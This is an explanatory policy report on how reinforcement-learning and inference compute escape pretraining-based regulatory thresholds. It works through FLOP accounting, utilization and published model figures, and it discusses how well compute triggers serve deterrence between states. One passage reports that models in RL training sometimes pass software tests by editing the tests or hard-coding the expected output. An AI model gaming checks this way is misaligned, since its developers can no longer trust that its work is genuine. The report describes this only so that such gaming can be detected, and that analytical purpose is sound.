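# Reinforcement learning and inference compute outside pretraining-run thresholds

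## What a compute trigger counts, and where a model's compute goes

Proposals to limit dangerous AI projects often rely on the amount of computation used to train a model. A threshold is a specific amount written into a rule, and a trigger is a threshold that, when crossed, should prompt a response from a regulator or a rival state. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and a 2023 United States executive order, no longer in force, set one of 10^26. Both were written when nearly all of a model's computation went into pretraining, the long first phase of training in which a model learns to predict text or other data.

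A compute trigger tied only to the pretraining run can miss a large gain in ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how developers use computation, worked with writers from Google DeepMind's policy team to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-high. The second is probably the same base model with extra training in reasoning and more time to think before it answers. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. The added training probably used less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's pretraining, and using the same amount for more pretraining would have barely moved the scores. The shared base and the amount of added compute are Epoch AI's best guesses, and some of the gain comes from the longer thinking. If these guesses are right, a trigger set on the pretraining run would have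 treated both models the same.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

A compute trigger counts floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use. A total in FLOP measures an amount of computation, whereas the FLOP per second that chip makers quote is a speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a conversion between the two. An NVIDIA A100, with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, 10,000 of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because real workloads achieve only a share of the peak speed, called their utilization.

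A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For pretraining, engineers use a simple estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, takes about twice as many operations, so it adds four. The estimate leaves out some smaller terms, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the active parameters should be counted.

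The reference case is an invented model with 100 billion parameters, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The developer then spends another 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, 4% above the threshold.

### Where the compute goes

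According to Epoch AI, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. The training that follows pretraining is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which is usually a short round of further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), which is the part that has grown. In RL, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and is adjusted towards the attempts that scored well. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. To produce rollouts, the developer has to run the model, often at great length, so much of the computation in this phase is not training in the narrow sense.

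Inference compute is the computation used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference during training, which produces rollouts or data, from inference at deployment, which serves a user's task. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For the reference model, that is 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 2 × 10^15 FLOP for a 10,000-token answer. The model would have to generate 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was pretrained on, for its inference compute to match its pretraining compute.

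No single answer uses close to that much compute. But whoever runs the model can use a great deal of it on the few tasks that matter most. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP gets ten thousand times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. He adds that many current techniques stop improving performance well before inference is scaled up that far.

Developers also use compute for work other than training or running the model itself. They have existing models write training text for new ones, and they build separate reward models to score attempts in the RL phase. They use distillation, in which a model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). They also run experiments, many of them small and many abandoned, to decide how to do the final run. The usual counts omit most of this compute. Epoch AI notes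 that policies typically count only the student's run in distillation and leave out the teacher, and its own published estimates of training compute exclude the generation of synthetic data.

A rule can try to cover more compute by using a cumulative count, which adds up the compute from every phase that contributed to a model, including its earlier versions. Whether the reference case exceeds 10^25 depends on which count the rule uses.

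### Why training compute became the proxy

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for the measure in mid-2024, shortly before OpenAI announced o1, and some of their reasons are practical. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has a strong incentive to do so when the run will use tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still in training. The measure also spares small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and other computing. The hardware is also physical and scarce, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists its concentrated supply chain among the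 reasons researchers favour compute.

The other reason was that compute tracked ability. Scaling laws, which are regularities researchers found in past training runs, link more pretraining compute to lower prediction error. Lower error tends to go with better performance on tasks, and better performance with greater risk. A developer who cut compute to stay under a threshold would therefore get a weaker model, whereas one who wanted a lower benchmark score might get it without making the model much weaker. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that all these relationships are loose. They called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and wanted it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing.

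Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count pretraining alone, but some of their reasons are now weaker. They wrote that scaling laws describe pretraining compute, so a combined total had no empirical basis. Soon afterward, OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a chart, which Ord reproduces, of scores on a mathematics competition rising with RL compute. The chart covers one benchmark from one company, but it is the kind of evidence that had been missing. Heim and Koessler also considered fine-tuning too small to matter. It usually took around 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew, apart from a small robotics model. The RL phase of the reference case comes to 16%. Their remaining objection was that many downstream developers repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and re-measuring each version would be impractical. That is still true of small adaptations, but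 it is a weak reason to exclude one large RL phase that the original developer runs before release.

They did consider post-training, citing estimates that it can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Applied to the reference case, those multiples would make the model comparable to one pretrained on 4.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. They argued that regulators should choose the threshold by looking at finished products, perhaps with a tenfold safety margin, and that post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others with far more pretraining.

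That answer works if every developer improves its models after pretraining by roughly the same amount. It looks weaker if two developers can start from equal pretraining runs and use very different amounts of compute on RL. Epoch AI criticizes the measure but would still keep it, because developers allocate compute roughly in advance, auditors can check it afterwards, and the most capable models will probably still come from the developers that use the most compute.

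### What a deterrence trigger has to do

The case so far concerns regulators and the companies they oversee. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff between rival states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A state that bids for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They have a motive whether the state loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which may let it dominate them. Their responses could escalate from espionage to covert interference with training runs, then to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are describing a dynamic between major powers, not recommending attacks.

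In this account, a rival's judgement about a project's purpose and danger provokes sabotage, and a single rival that believes the risk is unacceptable is enough. The paper's leading example of a dangerous project is an "intelligence recursion", AI research that proceeds without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues give no number of operations when they describe the standoff, so a compute trigger would be someone else's attempt to make MAIM precise. They class defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one that needs continual adjustment and has no purely technical fix. They think highly of compute as a measure, citing a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance, but they use it to argue for controls on chips.

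Their own example of a recursion shows how difficult that attempt could be. They imagine 10,000 copies of one AI doing research, each at about 100 times human pace. The copies run on inference compute, so once the AI exists, the recursion could begin without any new pretraining run for a trigger to count.

Even where there is such a run, deterrence needs a more accurate compute count than a reporting rule does. A rough count is enough for a reporting rule because the developer calculates it, the regulator can ask for the records, and an error mostly just creates paperwork. Under the EU's Act, a provider has up to two weeks to notify the Commission and may then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler's defence of the proxy depends on this leniency, because they argue that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and final its consequences should be. A trigger for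 sabotage would attach the most drastic consequences to the same crude measure.

A rival state also has no right to the developer's records. It must detect from outside that the threshold has been crossed, or use inspection rights it has negotiated. Heim and Koessler count external verification among the advantages of compute, but they rely largely on the companies that rent out chips, and a state-backed project with its own data centres doesn't rent from them.

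Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to strike before a project "nears completion". In the reference case, however, a count of pretraining alone never reaches 10^25, and a cumulative count reaches it only when the RL phase is about 71% complete. By then the developer has used 96% of the total compute, so a rival with perfect information would have only the last 4% of the compute run to react. A trigger on planned compute would leave more time, though a plan is easier to hide or change than a running data centre.

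Both sides must also get the same number from the same facts. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their main thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and researchers disagree on whether to count post-training and inference. For the reference case, one government could honestly count 9 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that the project is within the limit, while its rival honestly counts 1.04 × 10^25 and concludes that it is a breach. How much this disagreement matters depends on what the rival can do about it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of MAIM, raises the possibility that AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile attack alone, which the critique considers dangerously unstable.

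The United States and China agreed to hold talks on "super intelligence" in September 2026. Ahead of a November meeting in Shenzhen, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the talks aim more modestly to share practices for testing advanced models and to open a direct channel for serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo points out that the two governments would still have to agree on a threshold for such incidents.

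## How reinforcement-learning training uses compute

Whether the reference case crosses 10^25 FLOP depends on how a rule treats its reinforcement learning (RL). Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, but in RL the model generates most of its own training material. It has to keep generating more because each update changes the model and makes its earlier attempts slightly out of date.

Developers use RL in two main ways, which Lambert (2026) distinguishes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. The older use teaches a model the style and tone that people prefer. The other, RL with verifiable rewards, trains a model on tasks where a program can check the result. Much of reasoning models' ability comes from this second kind of RL, which the reference case assumes.

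### One step, from tasks to new weights

Each step begins with a batch of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software faults to repair. The reference case uses 1,000 tasks per step. Developers prepare the pool of tasks in advance and can be selective. The AI company Reflection started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million of the hardest and best made, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

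The current model then makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each task. The reference case has 16 rollouts per task, which is the usual number in ByteDance's production runs according to *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). A rollout can be one long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, or a working session in which the model runs commands, reads the results and tries again. At 31,250 tokens each, the 16,000 rollouts in one step total 500 million tokens.

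Next, the developer scores the rollouts. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known one, and for software it can run tests. When no program can check the result, a reward model or a judge (a second AI model that grades the work) scores it. Reflection used both a program and a judge for software tasks, because models sometimes pass a test by editing it or by writing the expected output into the code. The judge reviewed solutions that had passed and could overturn the result. Judging also takes chips and time. In one task reported in *RollPacker* (2025), a language model did the grading, and scoring took 7% of each step.

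A raw score is not yet a training signal, since a success means little on a task that the model always solves. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each rollout with the others for the same task. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the formula for a rollout's advantage:

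advantage = (score − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 4 of the 16 rollouts score 1 and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

The training chips then run forward and backward passes over the rollouts and adjust the model's parameters, or weights. This makes tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and tokens from those with a negative advantage less likely. The algorithm usually limits how much one update can change the model.

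Finally, the training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts. Many developers use separate pools of chips for updates and generation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a small example, with 8 chips for updates, 16 for generation and a transfer of weights after every update. Reflection's system had the same basic design, with up to 1,920 chips for updates and 8,576 for generation. These transfers cross a network, which matters more when the two pools are at different sites.

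### Counting the operations

RL combines the cost of generating tokens, about 2 FLOP per parameter, with the cost of training on them, about 6. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds them up for each step:

FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × rollout tokens + 6 × parameters × tokens used in updates

The two token counts can differ greatly. If all 16 rollouts for a task succeed, or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, although in the reference case the group has used 500,000 tokens and 10^17 FLOP. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *RODS* that the learning signal is concentrated on tasks that the model solves about half the time. As the model improves, more tasks in a fixed pool become too easy, so to get useful groups a developer has to generate more rollouts than it trains on, or find new tasks. Developers also discard some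 rollouts for practical reasons. Reflection dropped rollouts that overran a deadline, and kept a group only if enough of its rollouts had finished.

The reference case assumes that the developer trains on a quarter of the generated tokens. With 100 billion parameters, the RL phase works out as follows:

- Tokens generated in RL: 8,000 steps × 1,000 tasks × 16 rollouts × 31,250 tokens = 4 × 10^12
- Generation: 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^12 tokens = 8 × 10^23 FLOP
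- Updates: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 tokens = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The RL phase therefore takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, 57% of which goes to generating rollouts. If training means only adjusting parameters, then only the updates are added to the 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, and the total is 9.6 × 10^24, below the European threshold of 10^25. Including the rollouts raises the total to 1.04 × 10^25, above the threshold.

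A developer could arrive at the narrower count in good faith. veRL, a software framework for RL, reports chip utilization for weight updates only. *Planner-R1* (2025) calculates its training FLOP from those figures, acknowledges that they exclude generation, and leaves a full tally to future work. If the developer of the reference model did the same, it would report a total below the threshold because of what its software logs.

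A count of updates alone also depends heavily on the training method. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares GRPO with evolution strategies, a method that tries out slightly altered copies of a model and learns from how well each one scores. Evolution strategies need no backward pass, so their model compute is all generation, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In these experiments, on a model with about 3 billion parameters, GRPO used only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many operations as evolution strategies. A rule that counted only forward and backward training passes would include most of the compute for GRPO and none for evolution strategies. The runs were tiny and are not evidence that the method would work for a frontier model, but a developer subject to a threshold would have a reason to test whether it does.

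Even with rollouts included, the compute count depends on other choices. Many RL systems run a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, to keep the new one from drifting too far, which adds another forward pass. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives 8 FLOP per parameter per token for RL without a reference model and 10 with one, assuming the developer trains on every token. *Evaluation and Restoration* also gives 10, or 12 if the system needs a separate pass to recover the probabilities that the model gave its tokens when it generated them.

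The two papers also differ on whether to count prompt tokens. *Understanding Reasoning* includes them, whereas *Evaluation and Restoration* leaves them out. The difference is small for a short mathematics problem but can be large for an agent, because every command returns new text and the conversation keeps growing. Reflection's system cached earlier results, with a hit rate above 94%, so the model rarely had to process the same text twice. Even so, for much of the run the model processed more new text than it generated.

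The table applies several of these counts to the reference case.

| What the count includes | RL phase (FLOP) | Total with pretraining (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 6 × 10^23 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Updates and generated tokens | 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^25 |
| Updates, generated tokens, and a reference model run on the tokens used in updates | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| Updates, generated tokens, and an equal number of input tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.12 × 10^25 |

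None of these totals includes the judge's compute. The result also depends on the assumption that the developer trained on a quarter of the generated tokens. If the developer trained on all of them, the RL phase would take 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting only the updates would put the model over 10^25 FLOP if the share were above about 42%. The model would stay under that threshold, even counting both updates and generation, if the share were below about 8%.

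That lower range is plausible. *Divergent Paths* (2026) gives a token-by-token account of an RL run for agents, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Generation, including the text that the model read, took 89% of the FLOP, all of which a count of updates alone would have missed. Updates took the other 11%, which the compute formula implies was spent training on only about 4% of the tokens that the model processed.

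### From FLOP to chip-hours

A total in FLOP doesn't show how many chips the work occupied, or for how long. That also depends on utilization:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600)

An NVIDIA H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. At 30% utilization, the reference case's pretraining run takes about 8.4 million chip-hours. At 5% utilization, its RL phase takes about 7.9 million chip-hours. RL then accounts for 13% of the combined FLOP and 48% of the combined chip time.

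The 5% is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI use the same conversion in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) to estimate what companies spend on training. They assume a lower utilization for RL than for pretraining because so much of RL is inference, but they offer no measurements, and their ranges for RL differ. The text gives 5% to 20%, while the appendix gives 1% to 10% as the 10th and 90th percentiles. Both give 15% to 35% for pretraining. With pretraining utilization held at 30%, RL would take 19% of the reference case's chip time at 20% utilization, 32% at 10%, and 82% at 1%.

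The 30% figure for pretraining may be too high. Reflection measured 21% in steady running and 18% including the slow periods after restarts, although its chips were newer and had a higher peak. At 18%, pretraining the reference model would take 14 million chip-hours, and RL's share of the total would drop to 36% if RL stayed at 5%. Reflection also spent only 77% of its pretraining run's duration on steps that it kept, and lost the rest to failures, restarts and other uses of the cluster.

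### Why utilization is low in RL

Generation is slow mainly because the chip has to read so much from memory. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip reads the parameters and the stored record of the text so far but does little arithmetic with each byte. In pretraining, the chip processes many tokens at once, so it can use the same parameters many times before it needs new data.

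*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) quantifies this for an NVIDIA H20, which has a lot of memory bandwidth for its computing speed. With 64 answers in progress at once, the workload needs about 11 FLOP for every byte read, but the chip can do 74 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte. Even at 80% of its memory bandwidth, the chip therefore reaches only 12% of its peak computing speed. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so the same workload would reach about 3% of the H100 peak used here. Larger batches would raise these percentages, as far as the chip's memory allows.

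This makes 5% utilization look plausible for the RL phase of the reference case. If updates ran at 30% utilization and generation at 3%, the combined figure would be about 5%. Generation would account for 57% of the phase's FLOP but 93% of its chip time.

Chips also sit idle because rollouts vary widely in length, and in a synchronous system the update waits for the slowest rollout in the batch. In a run training a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 chips, He and colleagues found that the first chip to finish stood idle for about 76% of the generation period. They estimate that leading systems waste more than 46% of chip resources overall.

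An asynchronous system lets the generating chips keep producing new rollouts while the model is being updated. Reflection needed one because, although its median rollout took about 12 minutes, about one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours. The drawback is that the model learns from slightly outdated rollouts, which in Reflection's case were five versions behind on average.

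Asynchronous systems can still leave the training chips waiting. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used 20 servers for generation and 8 for updates to train the 32-billion-parameter version of its Olmo 3 reasoning model, and the 8 spent 75% of their time waiting for data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that generation used about 5 times as much compute as updates. Its figures imply a ratio closer to 10, because 8 servers working a quarter of the time are equivalent to 2 working full-time. For the smaller version, which used 7 servers for generation and 2 for updates, the same calculation gives the published ratio of 14 to 1. These ratios compare the time chips spent working, and the ratio in FLOP could be quite different.

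Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured electricity use for the same family of models. The chips that generated rollouts drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips, which were mostly idle, drew 130 to 220 watts each.

### What the measurements agree on

Researchers have measured the split between generation and updates in at least four units, and the table keeps them apart.

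| Source | What it measures | Share for generation |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Time, 32-billion-parameter models, answers of up to about 16,000 tokens | 84% (code), 91% (mathematics) |
| *RollPacker* | Time, one task with a language model as judge | 71% |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Time, first 60 steps of their own runs | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Chips assigned, at the largest configuration | 82% |
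| Morrison and colleagues | Energy, all post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model | 87% |
| *Divergent Paths* | FLOP, including text the model read | 89% |

Generation takes the largest share of training time in every case, and that share grows with the length of the answers. It exceeded 95% when He and colleagues allowed answers of 32,000 tokens or more. Gholipour and colleagues attribute their low figures to the shorter answers in their data, and cite earlier measurements from about 70% to over 90%. The reference case, with 31,250 tokens per rollout, belongs at the upper end of these measurements.

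Only the last row of the table can be used directly in a FLOP count. Generation runs chips at low utilization, so its shares of time, chips and energy would overstate its share of total operations. A developer that publishes how long its chips ran has therefore not disclosed how much computation they did.

Reflection's model shows how wide the remaining uncertainty can be. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. RL used about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or about 7.1 million chip-hours if they all ran throughout. The model's 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Reflection doesn't report utilization for RL, but at 1% to 10% of the chips' peak, the RL phase could have used between 6 × 10^23 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is from less than a fifth of the pretraining compute to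 1.7 times as much.

Better software will also reduce the number of chip-hours that a given amount of RL requires. A model's attempts at a task, as He and colleagues noticed, often repeat long stretches of its previous attempts. Their system uses the old text as a guess at the new text, and the model checks several tokens in one pass instead of writing them one by one. Together with better scheduling, this made RL up to 2.6 times as fast. The model still has to process every token, and it does some extra work on wrong guesses, so the FLOP total would if anything go up. At the full speed-up, the RL phase of the reference case would need about 3 million chip-hours instead of 7.9 million, and a developer working under a fixed limit on chip-hours could do 2.6 times as much RL.

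## How large reinforcement-learning phases have become and what they add

In the reference case, the RL phase uses 16% as many operations as pretraining. Published figures for real models range from far below 16% to well above it, and the higher figures are more recent.

### The first reasoning models

Until about September 2024, most language models received 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The gap was larger for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for all post-training, or 0.2% as much. These figures exclude the training of DeepSeek's R1 series of models, from which DeepSeek distilled part of V3's reasoning ability.

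Reasoning models soon changed the proportions. OpenAI presented o3 four months after releasing o1, with a chart that plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. On the chart, o3 had ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI concludes that the chart almost certainly shows only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on it scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total compute could hardly do competition mathematics. The chart gives the ratio of the two models' compute but not the absolute amount for either.

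DeepSeek disclosed more about its reasoning model R1, which was built on V3 and scored close to o1 on benchmarks. Epoch AI relays an estimate by Ege Erdil that R1's RL phase generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20% of V3's pretraining. Other figures suggest a smaller phase. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) cites 100,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed account that put the cost of R1's RL stage at about $294,000.

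At the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed for V3, that sum would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3. The chips could perform at most 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time in the 16-bit format common in training. Erdil's estimate is therefore too high, unless much of the work ran in a faster 8-bit format. At 5% to 20% utilization, R1's RL phase would have used 2.6 × 10^22 to 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% to 3% of the compute for V3's pretraining.

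Other developers got good results from even less. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had benchmark scores comparable to R1's after 140,000 chip-hours of RL. Assuming 30% utilization, Epoch AI estimates this at about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying Llama model. The figure would be lower if utilization was below 30%. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used only 90 RL steps and less than 10^20 FLOP, under 0.01% of its pretraining compute. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other developers' models (R1 for NVIDIA and OpenAI's o3-mini for Microsoft), so these small RL phases built on larger ones that other developers had already run.

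### RL approaches the size of pretraining

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that this growth would soon slow. If RL compute kept rising tenfold every few months, it would match the largest total training budgets within perhaps a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as those budgets, about fourfold a year. In the reference case, for example, a tenfold larger RL phase would take 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and slightly more than double the total, to 2.3 × 10^25. Another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1.5 × 10^26, more than six times that.

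xAI may have reached that point first. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a bar chart in which RL compute looks about as large as pretraining compute. Much depends on what the bars measure. If they show chip time, and if xAI's chips ran at the utilization assumed in the reference case (30% in pretraining and 5% in RL), equal bars would mean that RL took only a sixth as many operations.

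OpenAI had meanwhile focused on RL instead of a bigger base model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks. According to Epoch AI, the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training could match spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the older post-training. OpenAI could have tried the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training data and more time than it was likely to have, given its competition.

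Epoch AI's comparison is an estimate and covers only the final training runs, including post-training. If it is right, any threshold between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, even if it counted both pretraining and post-training. Epoch AI also notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, and the models with the most compute didn't clearly outperform them.

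DeepSeek's next disclosure, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), puts the post-training budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining. That share is at least fifty times the 0.2% for V3 a year earlier, but V3 had distilled its reasoning ability from the R1 series. The new share is roughly double the 5.5% implied for R1, or more.

DeepSeek split this training across several runs. It trained separate specialists for six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, each with a large amount of RL. The specialists then produced training data for the final model, which went through thousands of further RL steps. DeepSeek followed a similar plan for V4 in 2026, training the specialists separately and then distilling them into one model. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of six models, also used specialists trained with RL for its largest model, but merged them by combining their weights.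 If the developer of the reference model split its RL evenly among six specialists and a final run, each would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the European threshold, so a rule applied to each run separately would be unlikely to cover any of them.

DeepSeek's larger V4 model closely matches the reference case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. The usual estimate from these figures is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the European threshold. That estimate leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens, so the true figure could already be above 10^25. If it isn't, post-training compute equal to just over 3% of pretraining compute would take the total over the threshold. At 10%, the total would be about 1.07 × 10^25.

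The table collects the figures. They use different units, and some include all post-training, so they don't form a single trend.

| Model | Size relative to pretraining | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2% | Chip-hours, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 5.5%, or roughly 1% to 3% | Chip-hours, or FLOP, both derived from the reported cost |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | Under 1% | FLOP, estimated by Epoch AI |
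| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 0.01% | FLOP, estimated by Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100% | Unclear, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Over 10% | Cost, all post-training |
| Reflection's Beam model (2026) | About 220%, or from under 20% to 170% | Chip-hours, or FLOP at 1% to 10% utilization |
| Reference case | 94%, or 16% | Chip-hours, or FLOP |

Epoch AI's forecast has been only partly tested, because there appears to be no public estimate of RL compute for the leading closed models of 2026. The Grok 4 chart suggests that at least one leading developer brought RL up to the scale of pretraining on schedule or early. Reflection did so in chip time, though with a much smaller model than the forecast was about. In November 2025, Ord judged in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that point but were probably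 close. Outsiders can't tell whether growth then slowed to fourfold a year without at least two comparable figures from the same company.

### How much pretraining the gains are worth

A compute trigger needs a way to express an improvement in ability as an amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* offers one, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original model's pretraining compute to match the improved model. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the pretraining compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

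Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended thinking, which allowed Epoch AI to separate the effect of the training from that of the longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Because such gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3 for each. The separation is imperfect because Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking.

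With a tenfold gain, the reference model would perform like one pretrained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 10^26 threshold in the former American order. With only the training share of that gain, it would perform like one pretrained on about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Both figures are well above the European threshold, although the model's actual pretraining compute is below it. The full range of estimates is much less informative because it runs from 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which means no gain, to 9 × 10^26.

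Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to guess the base models, and some test questions may have been in the models' training data. The curve doesn't account for other improvements in training methods, which Epoch AI thinks may have made the gain look smaller than it was.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which it had pairs of models, and little on tests of creative writing or of guessing where a photograph was taken. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Benchmarks tend to use tasks with easily checked answers, which also suit RL best, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain on everyday work. A smaller gain on everyday work is little reassurance for a trigger aimed at automated AI research,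 because the gains are largest in mathematics and programming.

### The shape of an RL scaling curve

The compute-equivalent gain compares a model before and after training. It can't show what a larger RL phase would add. Khatri and colleagues set out to measure this with more than 400,000 chip-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 53,000 mathematics problems, less 1,000 that they held back for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the held-back problems, and they recorded the average share it got right. They then fitted this curve:

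score − starting score = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL, and C_mid is the amount that yields half of the possible gain. B sets how steeply the score rises around that midpoint. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the preferred method, so reaching 80% of the possible gain takes four times as much compute as reaching 20%. The curve then flattens, reaching 99% of the gain at ten times C_mid.

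Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000, where it closely matched the model's actual results. A larger model also followed its predicted curve. Across three repeated runs, the margin of error on the ceiling was about 0.02, on a scale where 1 means every attempt succeeds.

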